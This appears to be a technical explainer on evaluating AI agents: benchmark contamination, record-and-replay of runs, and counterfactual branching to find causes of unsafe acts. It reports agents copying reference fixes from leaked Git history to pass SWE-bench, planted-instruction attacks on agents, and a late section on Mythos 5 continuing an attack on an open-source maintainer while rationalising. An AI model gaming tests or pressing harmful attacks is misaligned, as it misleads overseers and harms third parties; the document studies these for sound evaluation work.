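SWE-bench provides the best-known case of such a mistake. Each task gives the agent an open-source project as it stood before its developers fixed a particular bug. The image also contains the project's Git history, which records changes to its files. In 2025, users discovered that some images included history from after that point, including the fix. An agent could list every recorded change, find the one that fixed its bug and copy it. One agent working on the testing tool pytest wrote that later versions had already fixed the problem and that it should apply the same fix.

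SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to remove the later history when they built the images, but their code left some of it behind. Git keeps a change for as long as any branch or label refers to it, so returning a project to an old version doesn't delete what came afterwards. The maintainers released new images without the later changes. They believed the fault had affected very few runs, but they had done only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old trajectories.

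They had read many trajectories without noticing the problem, because only recent models had begun to use the extra history. An unchanged environment image can therefore become a worse test as models improve.

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same mistake in two related benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE, whose images contained each project's history up to the day someone copied it. Poolside, which develops coding models, removed the history from its own copies. An agent then tried to download the history of Django, a web development tool, from GitHub and search it for the fix. Poolside considered blocking GitHub altogether but found this harder than it expected.

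In 57% of the trajectories Cursor reviewed, Claude Opus 4.8 found the published fix online and reproduced it almost word for word. It took the fix from the history inside the image in 9%. Cursor now gives the agent a project whose history has a single entry, and restores the real history only for scoring. This prevents the agent from finding the fix in the history, but it also removes earlier entries that a programmer could legitimately consult to see how a bug arose.

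Testers can also look for copying afterwards. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a script that compares submitted fixes with the developers' own. It ignores comments and counts a match if every changed section of the developers' fix appears word for word in the submission. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked, an average of 6.7% of fixes matched. Some matches are coincidental, since a one-line bug may have only one obvious fix. The script would miss a copied fix if the agent had renamed a variable in it.

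An old submission called Honeycomb had a match rate of 78.7%, probably because of a filing error. It contained 2,236 repairs instead of 500, and most of the extra ones seem to have been the reference answers. Only 16 of the 500 that counted matched. SWE-bench plans to ask for an explanation whenever the match rate exceeds 20%, and the Honeycomb case suggests that this is wiser than disqualifying submissions automatically.

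Separately, SWE-bench's scoring code, which read test results from a log, couldn't interpret some that ran over several lines. After researchers corrected the code and added more tests, they found 64 faulty repairs that the original scorer had passed in a smaller version of the benchmark.

In a safety test, a leftover answer could make an agent look better behaved than it is. The people who build the mailbox image might leave behind the script that creates the emails, with a comment that identifies the planted email. An agent searching the disk for information about its task could find the comment and avoid the trap. Every run from that image would contain the same hint, so even 500 runs without a failure would be weak evidence of how the agent handles a real attack. Before saving an image, its builders can search it for the planted text, the attacker's address and the names of the scoring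 files.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its version numbers

Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 4.0 of the command-line benchmark in August 2026, changing the resources, the tasks and what the version number means.

Version 4.0 of the benchmark has new limits on time, memory and processing power, set with the method from Anthropic's resource study, which starts by running the tasks with far more than they need. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses the task or exceeds its output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time in some runs. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

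The maintainers corrected the instructions, environments or scorers of 19 tasks and removed eight others:

- Two no longer separated the models, because every current model solved them in all five attempts.
- Two led models to refuse.
- Two had solutions that were publicly available.
- Two had faults that the maintainers couldn't resolve, in their quality or in the computers they would run on.

Removing tasks changes the average even if the agents stay the same. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and the maintainers drop two that everyone solves, its score falls from 50% to 49%.

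A safety benchmark should be more cautious than a capability benchmark about removing tasks that every model passes. An agent that leaks a salary file once in 200 runs has about a 98% chance of passing all five runs of a five-run test. A later model might also fail a task that all current models pass, and its developer would want to know. Refusals need different treatment too, since a refusal may be the result the tester wanted.

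Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers, and each part indicates what testers should do with old results. The mailbox examples here show how a safety test could use the same system.

| Part that changes | What the maintainers have changed | What to do with old runs | Example for the mailbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Anything that affects the agent: tasks, instructions, data, tools or resources | Rerun the agent | They add 20 emails to the inbox |
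| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The scorer | Score the stored runs again | They start counting salaries pasted into the body of an email |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that shouldn't affect results | Reuse the old scores | They correct a spelling mistake in the task's description |

Rescoring stored runs takes much less compute than rerunning the agent. Suppose the old scorer found six leaks in 500 mailbox runs. A new scorer reads the body of each message and finds three more, which raises the leak rate from 1.2% to 1.8% without any new calls to the model. The testers can do this only if they saved the text of the emails. If they logged only the names of attachments, they would have to run all 500 tests again.

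One of Terminal-Bench's examples of a third-part change includes replacing a floating software version with a fixed one. This shouldn't affect the agent if the fixed version is the one that earlier runs used. But if the software changed between two earlier runs, those runs took place in different environments, and fixing the version now doesn't make them comparable. Testers would need a record of what was installed for each run to know whether they could reuse the scores.

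If a provider has withdrawn last year's model, nobody can test it on the new version of a benchmark. A tester who kept an image of the old version can still run this year's model in it, so that both models are tested with the same files, programs and scoring errors. However, any live websites used in the test will have changed in the meantime.

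## Recording a run and replaying it

Suppose the office agent leaks the salary file in one run out of 200, and the developer wants to know which other files it had open when it attached that file. The log doesn't show this, and the nearest snapshot is from 30 steps earlier. Continuing from that snapshot with a live model would probably produce a run without a leak. Deterministic replay instead feeds the recorded inputs back to the machine. The machine then passes through the same states, and the developer can stop it at any step.

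### Why recorded inputs are enough

Two executions of a program that start from the same memory and files differ only if something different comes in from outside, such as a network packet, the time or a random number, or if an event interrupts the program at a different moment. A recorder therefore needs to save only the starting state and these nondeterministic inputs, including the timing of interruptions, because re-executing the program reproduces its calculations and output.

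The timing of an input matters as much as its contents. Suppose an email arrived just after the mail program listed the inbox. If the replay delivers it just before the program lists the inbox, the list will include an extra message, and the replay will no longer follow the original run.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes record and replay as drawing a boundary around part of a computer. The replay software re-executes everything inside the boundary and reads from the record whatever came in from outside. Recorders differ mainly in where they put the boundary.

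### Recording whole machines and single programs

ReVirt, a system from 2002, records and replays an entire virtual machine. Its developers wanted to investigate break-ins, but an intruder who controlled the operating system could alter ordinary logs, and those logs left out too much to reconstruct an attack. ReVirt's recorder runs beneath the virtual machine, where an intruder inside the machine can't easily reach it. It starts from a copy of the disk made while the machine is switched off, then logs all outside input and the exact instruction at which each interrupt (a signal that makes the processor pause its current work) arrived. Logging added at most 8% to running times, and one disk could hold several months of logs. The same protection would be useful in safety tests where the agent might take over its machine.

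Developers at Mozilla built rr to record a group of programs without the operating system around them. It records at the boundary between the programs and the kernel, saving the result whenever a program makes a system call to ask the kernel for a file, the time or a network message. During replay, rr skips most of these calls and writes the saved results into the program's memory instead, so a replayed mail program would not contact a server. O'Callahan and colleagues report that programs that do little in parallel take less than twice as long to run while being recorded.

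However, rr isn't safe for recording hostile programs. It opens a hole in a program's sandbox to communicate with it, and O'Callahan and colleagues point out that a malicious program could escape through that hole. They assume that the programs they record are not malicious, which a safety tester can't do with an agent that writes and runs its own code.

Programs that use several processors at once are harder to record. Suppose two threads (parts of a program that can run at the same time) each mark a message as read and lower the unread count by one, starting from 40. If one thread finishes before the other starts, the count falls to 38, but if both read 40 before either writes, both write 39. The result can depend on a timing difference of a few billionths of a second, so an exact recorder would have to log the order in which the processors accessed memory.

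ReVirt's developers left that problem aside. rr runs only one thread at a time and records each switch between threads. This slows highly parallel programs a great deal and hides any fault that appears only when changes to memory reach different processors in different orders.

Engineers can instead make execution deterministic. A simulated clock, fixed random seeds and a fixed rule for switching threads remove variation that a recorder would otherwise have to log. Batch-invariant inference does the same for a model server. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies the idea to the code around the model. In Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, this code may not read the clock or draw random numbers directly. It takes the time from a recorded event and new IDs from a generator that always gives the same sequence.

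A recording can only reproduce the run it came from. With a fully deterministic system, evaluators can also change one email and rerun it, and any later difference must result from that change. But the system's builders have to control every source of variation, including those inside other people's software.

### What an agent's record contains

The model usually runs on someone else's server, so the tester can't re-execute it and instead treats its responses as outside inputs, like network packets. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defense for agents that use tools, takes this approach. Its replay feeds in the stored model outputs and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches. *PACE* reports runs with new model calls separately, as non-deterministic replications.

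For the mailbox test, a full record would include:

- *Model responses*, word for word, with the requests that produced them.
- *Tool results*, such as the inbox listing, including any errors.
- *Times* that the scaffold or the tools read from the clock.
- *Random values*, such as the ID that the mail program gives each message.

*AgentRewind* (2026) writes one record for each model call or tool call, with an identifier and a hash of the input. The record of a model call contains the messages, settings, tool descriptions and response. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name, arguments, returned value and any error. Each record also identifies the saved versions of the agent's files from just before and just after the call.

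Recorders can leave gaps that appear only when someone tries to replay the run. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that by default keeps only hashes of some tool results. A hash can reveal that a result has changed, but replay software can't use it to recover what the agent saw, such as an inbox listing. Retries cause a different problem, because a single call by the agent produces two network requests if the first attempt to reach the model fails and the second succeeds. Older versions of NovaFabric counted both requests.

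Records can also contain secrets. A complete record of the mailbox run, for example, includes the salary file if the agent read it. NovaFabric removes secrets that fit a set of known patterns, but it can miss others, such as passwords and personal data. The replay software also has to remove from each new request whatever the recorder removed, or the request won't match the recorded one.

### Replaying the mailbox run

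With a snapshot and a full record, the replay goes as follows:

1. The tester restores the mailbox and its self-hosted mail server from the snapshot, and sets the clock to the recorded starting time.
2. The scaffold starts with the original request to sort the mail. It writes its first request to the model, which the replay software intercepts.
3. The software finds the matching record and returns the saved response, a call to list the inbox.
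4. The scaffold executes this call in the restored mailbox. The software supplies the recorded times and random values, then compares the new listing with the saved one.
5. Steps like these repeat until the software returns the response that told the mail tool to forward the salary file. The developer can pause the machine here and see which files are open.
6. At the end, the tester compares the sent folder and the attacker's inbox with those from the original run.

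Many replay tools change the fourth step and return the saved tool result without executing the call. This is faster and can't send anything twice, but the mailbox never changes, so there is no machine state to inspect. *AgentRewind* avoids this problem by restoring the files saved for each step. Other tools save only the model's responses and execute every command, including those that contact the internet, so the replay needs a sandbox as much as the original run did.

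Now suppose the mail tool shows the age of each message and the tester forgot to set the clock. A message listed as three minutes old in the original run is now listed as two days old. The scaffold adds the new listing to the conversation, so its second request to the model differs from the original and matches no saved record. The saved response would probably still make sense, but comparing the text can't confirm that.

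### Matching requests to records

Programmers have long tested web software against recorded replies, kept in files called cassettes. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) applies the method to agents by recording each exchange with the model's provider. But the usual rules for matching a new request to a recorded one don't suit agents. According to Tessl's *request matching*, the Python tool VCR.py by default compares a request's method and web address and ignores its body. An agent sends every model request to the same address and puts the whole conversation in the body, so these defaults can't distinguish one request from another.

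Agent recorders therefore compare the contents. ActiveGraph hashes the complete model request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool descriptions. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. Changing a single character changes the hash.

An exact comparison can also fail over differences that don't matter, such as the order of the fields in a tool call. To avoid this, software can put requests into a standard form before comparing them. Khatchadourian warns against dropping fields just to get more matches. If the standard form left out the recipient's address, an email to a colleague would match the one to the attacker.

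The same request may also need different answers at different times. Suppose the agent lists the inbox, moves 25 emails into folders and lists the inbox again. The two list requests are identical, but the first should show 40 messages and the second 15. If the software always returned the first saved answer, the sorted emails would seem to be back in the inbox. Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, which documents a program for coordinating agents, describes the usual solution. Identical requests get their saved responses in the order they were recorded, and a further request after those run out counts as a divergence. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in multi-agent systems, uses a stricter replay that checks both a request's contents and its position in the run.

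### Strict and permissive replay

When a request has no match in the recording, the software can either stop, which is called strict replay, or send the request to the live model or tool, which is called permissive replay. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, offers web developers a similar choice. Its playback mode never uses the network, while its update mode sends unmatched requests over the network and records the replies.

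In ActiveGraph, strict replay compares new events with recorded ones, stops at the first difference and identifies the event where it appeared. Permissive replay makes a new model call for any request that has changed. Code that breaks the rules by reading the clock can pass a permissive replay but fail a strict one.

NovaFabric is strict by default and treats three situations as divergences: a model call with no saved response, a tool call with no match, and a saved response that the replay never used. Checking for unused responses catches replays that end early. If a change to the scaffold made the mailbox run stop after 20 emails, every request up to then might match even though the replay never reached the leak.

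Permissive replay can be dangerous in a safety test because a tool call without a saved result may have real effects. Seyedkazemi Ardebili limits this danger by sorting tool calls according to what they can change. Even in permissive mode, a call without a saved result runs only if the operator has allowed calls of that kind. But NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay without blocking them, so the sandbox still has to prevent the salary file from being sent out.

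A permissive replay that switches to a live model is also partly a new experiment. If the first 30 responses come from the record and the last ten from the live model, a leak at step 35 is new behavior, and the tester shouldn't report it as a repetition of the old leak.

### Three recorders for agents

agrepl, ActiveGraph and a system called Chronicle put the boundary in different places.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that records an agent's network traffic. It places a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and every outside service. To read encrypted traffic, it installs its own security certificate on the machine, so the agent's software accepts the proxy as the real service. Recording at the network works with agents written in any programming language and requires no changes to their code. For each step, agrepl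 computes a key and stores the response under it. During replay, it uses the key to find the response and blocks all outgoing network access.

Mudasiru tested agrepl with 250 replays across five workloads and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible. The median time per step fell by 98.3% because the replays didn't wait for a model. This shows that the method works on these five workloads, but 250 replays are much weaker evidence than 250 different recordings would be, because replays of one recording tend to succeed or fail together.

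When agrepl replays a run, it looks up the recorded responses from outside services but runs the agent's own program again. Its documentation calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution", which is true only of the calls to those services. A network proxy doesn't record when the program reads a local file, checks the machine's clock or draws a random number, so for the mailbox test, the tester would still need a snapshot and a controlled clock.

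*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records inside the agent's code instead. A developer marks each function that calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step, and Chronicle saves its inputs and outputs. It can then replay everything, or replay up to a chosen point and run new code from there. The developer can also choose any set of calls to run live.

This lets a developer check a repair against the incident that prompted it. Suppose the developer changes the mail tool to block attachments sent outside the company. Chronicle can return the saved model response that triggered the forwarding, then run the new mail tool on it. If the tool blocks the attachment, the repair would have stopped that leak. The test doesn't show whether a live agent would have got around the block by pasting the salaries into the message.

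Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents they built themselves. In one, a trading agent mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock instead of the roughly $1,000 requested. Tests with a cut point failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired one in all six cases. Tests that took every result from the record failed both versions, because the repaired tool never ran.

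They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught 51. Of the rest, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 affected only details that the tests ignored, so none of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input. A repair that blocked only the attacker's exact address would pass this kind of test but fail to stop an attack that used a different address.

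Full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row without calling a model. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this was partly by design, since their agents used simulated models with fixed responses. Chronicle also depends on developers to mark every function whose results can vary, because an unmarked one runs live during replay without any warning. It finds saved results by the function's name and call count, so it can return the wrong result if the order of calls changes. If new code read two emails in the opposite order, each request would get the other email's text, even though the call count would still be correct.

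ActiveGraph goes furthest, because its log is the agent's state. It calculates everything the agent has found or produced from a list of events, as a bank can calculate an account's balance from its transactions. The state changes only through a new event, so the log can't fall behind it. Each event can also include a link to the event that caused it, so an investigator could trace the forwarded file back to the model response that requested it and to the email that came before.

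Nakajima demonstrates this with an agent that researches companies for investors. One run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeating it gave an identical log. Both runs used recorded responses, so this doesn't show that a live model would produce the same log again. The log also covers only what goes through ActiveGraph. If the agent ran a command that started another program, the log would contain the command's result but not the information needed to rebuild the program's memory.

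### How closely a replay must match

Khatchadourian's financial agents often reached the same decision by different steps. Khatchadourian sets out five levels of comparison, shown here with examples from the mailbox test.

| What the tester compares | A difference this can reveal |
|---|---|
| Final decision | The agent forwards the file in only one run |
| Which tools the agent used | It searched the cloud drive in only one run |
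| The order of the tools, with repeats | It asked the user for approval after sending the file instead of before |
| The order and the arguments | It sent the file to a different address |
| The order, arguments and results | The same search found a different file |

A replay should match at the last level, because the model's choices come from the record. Reruns with a live model rarely do. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 made-up financial cases and calculated the share of runs that gave the most common result for each case. This share averaged 94–95% for decisions and 67–69% for the order of tools. When arguments and results also had to match, it fell to 52% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 45% for Claude Sonnet 5, where 33% would mean that all three runs differed in every case.

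The strictest standard for coding agents requires identical bytes. A trajectory counts as execution-reproducible if applying the agent's edits to the original version of the project gives exactly the files the agent left behind, and running its commands again prints exactly the same output. The rule comes from software distribution, where an identical rebuild shows that a program came from its published source code. For agents, it can expose a trajectory that someone invented afterwards.

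Many harmless commands would fail the second check. A test program that reports "3 passed in 0.12s" may take 0.13 seconds next time, and a directory listing may show new dates. These failures are still useful because each one reveals something that the trajectory depends on and the record doesn't control. In a safety test, it would make sense to investigate every difference and then list the ones to ignore, such as durations, before judging further replays.

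### What a successful replay establishes

When a replay runs the tools again and every result matches, it shows that the recorded actions produce the recorded outcome from the recorded starting state. This settles some disputes, such as when a developer says that a faulty mail server put the salary file in the attacker's inbox. The tester can replay the run and watch the agent's tool call put it there. A replay that takes tool results from the record shows only that the scaffold makes the same requests when it gets the same results. It doesn't test whether the tools would return those results.

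Neither kind of replay shows how often the model behaves this way, no matter how many times the leak is replayed. The replay software would return the forwarding response every time, even if the model would produce it only once in 200 new runs.

A successful replay also can't show that the record is complete. Suppose the agent read a file of medical records before it forwarded the salaries, and the recorder missed that call. Reading a file leaves the mailbox unchanged, so a replay without the call could reach the same final state. If the recorder had also dropped the medical records from the saved conversation, every request would still match.

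Khatchadourian tested a similar problem by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 runs. Repeated runs still agreed perfectly with each other, whether the first call or every call was missing from all the records. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only 24 runs, because the calls in the other 24 were optional. Comparing each record with a second list, made when the tools finished, exposed every deletion. But the same program produced both the record and the list, so an action that bypassed it would appear in neither.

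For the mailbox test, the mail server's log could be a more independent check, since it lists every message sent, whether or not the scaffold recorded the call. The tester also needs to prevent anyone from altering the records afterwards, which replay alone doesn't do.

### Why a new model soon leaves the record

A developer might want to test a new model on the old leak by serving it the saved tool results. The first request would probably match, since most agents begin by listing the inbox. After that, the new model might open the emails in a different order, or it might search the drive for "payroll" where the old one searched for "salaries", and the recording would contain no results for "payroll".

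Small differences are enough to cause this. If each of the new model's requests has a 90% chance of matching the record, only 12% of runs would still be on the recorded path after 20 requests. A match is more likely when the task leaves few choices. On another set of financial cases in *DFAH-Bench*, where every case required the same four lookups, two small models repeated their calls exactly in every valid run.

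Looser matching would keep more runs going, but it can give the model false information. In one *DFAH-Bench* case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In one run, it searched the history of earlier repairs for "missing cusip ticker corporate_actions" and found nothing. In the other two, it searched for "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. Software that treated these searches as equivalent could have returned the empty result for the second search, wrongly indicating that no history existed.

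Like recorded replies from a website, the saved results don't reflect what the new model does, so it's better to test the model in a restored mailbox with a running mail program.

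## Restarting from a saved point to find causes

A replay can show that the office agent forwarded the salary file soon after it opened the planted email, but not that the email was the cause. The agent might have sent the file for another reason, such as a colleague's earlier message about an audit. To find out, a tester can return to a state saved before the agent sent the file, change one thing and run the live model from there many times.

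Researchers more often look for causes by having a person or a language model read the transcript of a failed run and name the step that went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader can't tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should restart the agent from the same state with that thing removed or altered.

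*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes the simplest version of this method, in a physics simulator. The experimenter restores one snapshot into two branches, makes one change in only one of them, and compares the outcomes. One pair of branches is enough because the simulator always gives the same result from the same start. A language model may act differently each time, so a tester of agents needs to run many continuations with and without the change and compare how often the unsafe act occurs.

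### The procedure

1. Choose a run with an unsafe act and a snapshot from before the act. Pair the snapshot with the conversation up to that point.
2. Write down the one thing to change, the outcome to count and the number of continuations, n.
3. Restore the snapshot n times and change nothing. These runs are the control branch.
4. Restore it another n times and make the change in each copy.
5. Let the same model continue in every copy, with the same settings and limits. Mix the two kinds of run together in time, so that a busy server affects both.
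6. Score all the runs in the same way. The estimated effect is the unsafe rate in the changed branch minus the unsafe rate in the control branch.

Suppose the developer suspects that the agent mistook the attacker's address for a colleague's. The tester restores the mailbox to the moment before the agent opened the planted email. In the changed branch, the mail tool labels the address "outside the company". In a third branch, the tool adds an irrelevant label of about the same length, in case any new label makes the agent more careful.

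| Branch | Change | Leaks in 200 continuations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 60 | 30% |
| Irrelevant label | "received this week" | 56 | 28% |
| Warning label | "outside the company" | 24 | 12% |

The warning lowers the leak rate by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 26. The irrelevant label makes little difference, so the content of the warning seems to matter. But the agent still leaks in 12% of continuations, so a mistaken address is probably not the whole explanation.

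There was no leak in 88% of the continuations with the warning and 70% of the unchanged continuations in the control branch. Without the control branch, the tester could compare the warning's results only with the original run, which the tester chose because it leaked. The warning would then seem to have prevented the leak in 88% of cases.

The agent leaked in 30% of control continuations from this snapshot but in only one of 200 runs from the start, so something earlier in this run made a leak much more likely. The tester can run control branches from other snapshots to find where the rate rises. If it is 1% after 20 emails and 30% after 25, the cause is probably in emails 21 to 25 or in what the agent did with them.

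*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this kind of control in a benchmark of how well models diagnose other agents' mistakes. The agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunds and product recalls. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and replaces one action. The software then repeats the earlier actions, checks that every result matches the record byte for byte, and lets the original agent continue five times from the new action. It also runs five continuations from the original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

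Canale and Soulis also excluded failures where the agent often succeeded on a retry. Among the 62 failures they kept, the average success rate without a repair was 3.5%. Repairs from Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, raised that rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

When the researchers made a strong model intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. Benchmarks that score a diagnosis against a human or model label can miss this weakness. According to a study that Canale and Soulis cite, always blaming the last step would be correct 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks of this kind.

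A repair can work without addressing the original cause. In the mailbox test, blocking all attachments to outside addresses would stop the leak but wouldn't explain why the agent tried to send the file.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step that caused a failure. Shah's example is a customer support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund is the wrong step to blame, because it only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

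The tool can intervene at any step in five ways:

- It has the model choose its action again.
- It forces a particular action.
- It replaces the result of a tool call.
- It edits the conversation.
- It switches to another model from that step on.

The agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. The tool repeats this many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. Shah relies mainly on the first intervention, called resampling, which leaves the model and its instructions unchanged.

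Resampling an early step also resamples every later one. Suppose the office agent lists the inbox, opens the planted email and forwards the file. If the tool resamples the first step, the agent may list the inbox again but later decide not to forward anything. Listing the inbox would then seem to have caused the leak. Shah therefore blames the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would, because the agent is committed after that step.

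Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose the agent leaks only if it overlooks the outside address and also fails to ask the user for approval, and that it independently makes each mistake 30% of the time when it chooses again. If the tool keeps both mistakes from the original run, the agent always leaks. If the tool keeps one, the agent leaks 30% of the time, and if it keeps neither, 9%. Keeping a mistake therefore adds 21 percentage points to the leak rate when it is the first one kept and 70 when it is the second. The average, 45.5 points, is the mistake's Shapley value, and the values of the two mistakes add up to the full increase of 91 points, from 9% to 100%.

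Shah tested the tool on two artificial models of a run with known answers. In the first, the tool correctly identified the decisive step out of three. In the second, the failure required two mistakes, and the correct total was 91 points. The tool attributed 44 points to one mistake, 45 to the other and about zero to an irrelevant step. These results support the arithmetic, but they don't show that the tool finds the right step in a real agent's run. Shah's demonstrations with agents used imitation tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

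The tool measures how faithful a replay is by its action-match rate, which is how often the model repeats its recorded actions. Shah observed that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper gives no numerical match rate and doesn't compare restored runs with uninterrupted ones.

### Which step gets the blame

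In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) uses a four-step chain to show how much the choice of comparison matters. At the second step, a retrieval returns 0 or 1 at random. At the fourth, a tool call copies that value 90% of the time and otherwise uses the opposite one. The outcome is the average of these two values, and the first and third steps don't affect it. In the run to be explained, both values were 1, so the outcome was 1.

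The table shows how much resampling each step changes the average outcome, depending on the comparison.

| Step | Compared with the original run | Later random choices kept the same | Compared with an unchanged control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3. No effect | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Comparing against the original run can't distinguish the retrieval from a step that does nothing. In the next column, Mahale solves this by reusing the original run's random numbers for every later step. The last column uses a control like Canale and Soulis's, which keeps the original action at the chosen step and lets everything after it vary. Mahale doesn't report this calculation, but it follows from the chain's definition. This control also gives zero for the steps that do nothing, and it works with a hosted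 model, whose random numbers a tester can't access.

In 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule identified the tool call every time, while Mahale's measure identified the retrieval in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became fixed, which a developer needs to know to block the leak at the last moment. Mahale's measure finds the step that itself made the difference, which a developer needs to know to understand what misled the agent.

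A harmful step can still have a measured effect of zero. If the office agent always calls the forwarding tool once it has decided to send the file, resampling the call will produce the same call each time, so the leak rate won't change. Mahale therefore recommends checking how often the resampled action differs from the original. Effects can also cancel out. With the original random numbers, Mahale's measure gave exactly zero for the retrieval in about one run in ten, because the retrieval's direct effect and its effect through the tool call were equal and opposite.

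### When all the restored copies are wrong

The control branch shows what happens after a restore, which may differ from what would have happened in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using tools that sometimes failed at random and a fixed program in place of a model. From each of 24 saved states, they made five copies and also let the original run continue. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

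The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored it, every difference disappeared. The final scores had been the same throughout, so checking only the scores would not have revealed the fault.

If a control branch and a changed branch have the same fault, a tester can still compare them, but the result may not apply to the original run. One way to check is to keep the original run going. Chai and colleagues use checkpoints that allow this, because the source container can continue after the save.

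Editing only the conversation creates another mismatch. If the tester deletes the planted email from the conversation after the agent has written a draft with the salary file attached, the draft is still in the mailbox, but nothing in the agent's history explains it. Running the agent from this point measures only how seeing the email affects what it does next, given what it has already done. To measure the email's full effect, the tester has to restart from a point before the email arrived.

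The apparent source of text can also affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that presented models with identical false claims, either as their own earlier reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An edit to an agent's own notes may therefore have a different effect from the same words in an email.

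### Restarting Mythos 5 from edited summaries

In November 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues published branching experiments on the most serious run from UK AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. They started from a compaction summary instead of a snapshot of the machine. Scaffolds produce these summaries when a conversation gets too long for the model, which then continues from the summary instead of the full history. The original evaluation used the same process.

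The researchers made a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then edited it to suggest or state that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet. They prepared 16 such edits and tested nine versions of the experiment, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 edits, chosen at random from compatible combinations. They ran 25 continuations of each version, or 225 per model.

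Each continuation could last up to 50 turns. Claude Opus 5 simulated the tool results, drawing on the original transcripts, and classified the runs. A run counted as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

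The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behavior. Once about four edits were made, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs, compared with every run without the section. The prohibition clearly had a large effect, but 12% is still a high rate of violation, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would usually put a rule like this in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might work better.

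The researchers ran the same experiment on other models, and separately tested eight models in 100 new simulated hacking exercises not based on the incident's transcript. The table combines both sets of results. A "gap" means that a model often continued the attack in conditions where it gave the answer in the column's heading when asked.

| Model | Gap: "it would harm a real person" | Gap: "the maintainer is real" | Tried to deliver malicious code in the new exercises |
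|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Yes | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Slight at most | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Slight at most | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Slight at most | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None; it never continued | None | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Left out of the main comparison | Left out of the main comparison | 32% |

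The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it often recognized the simulation. The difference between the two "gap" columns shows that the result depends partly on the wording of the question. Models that stopped attacking usually did not undo what Mythos 5 had already done to the maintainer.

Models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they continued, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, they often gave reasons that didn't support their conclusion. For example, they took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all favoring the conclusion that would allow the attack. Mythos 5 used them most often.

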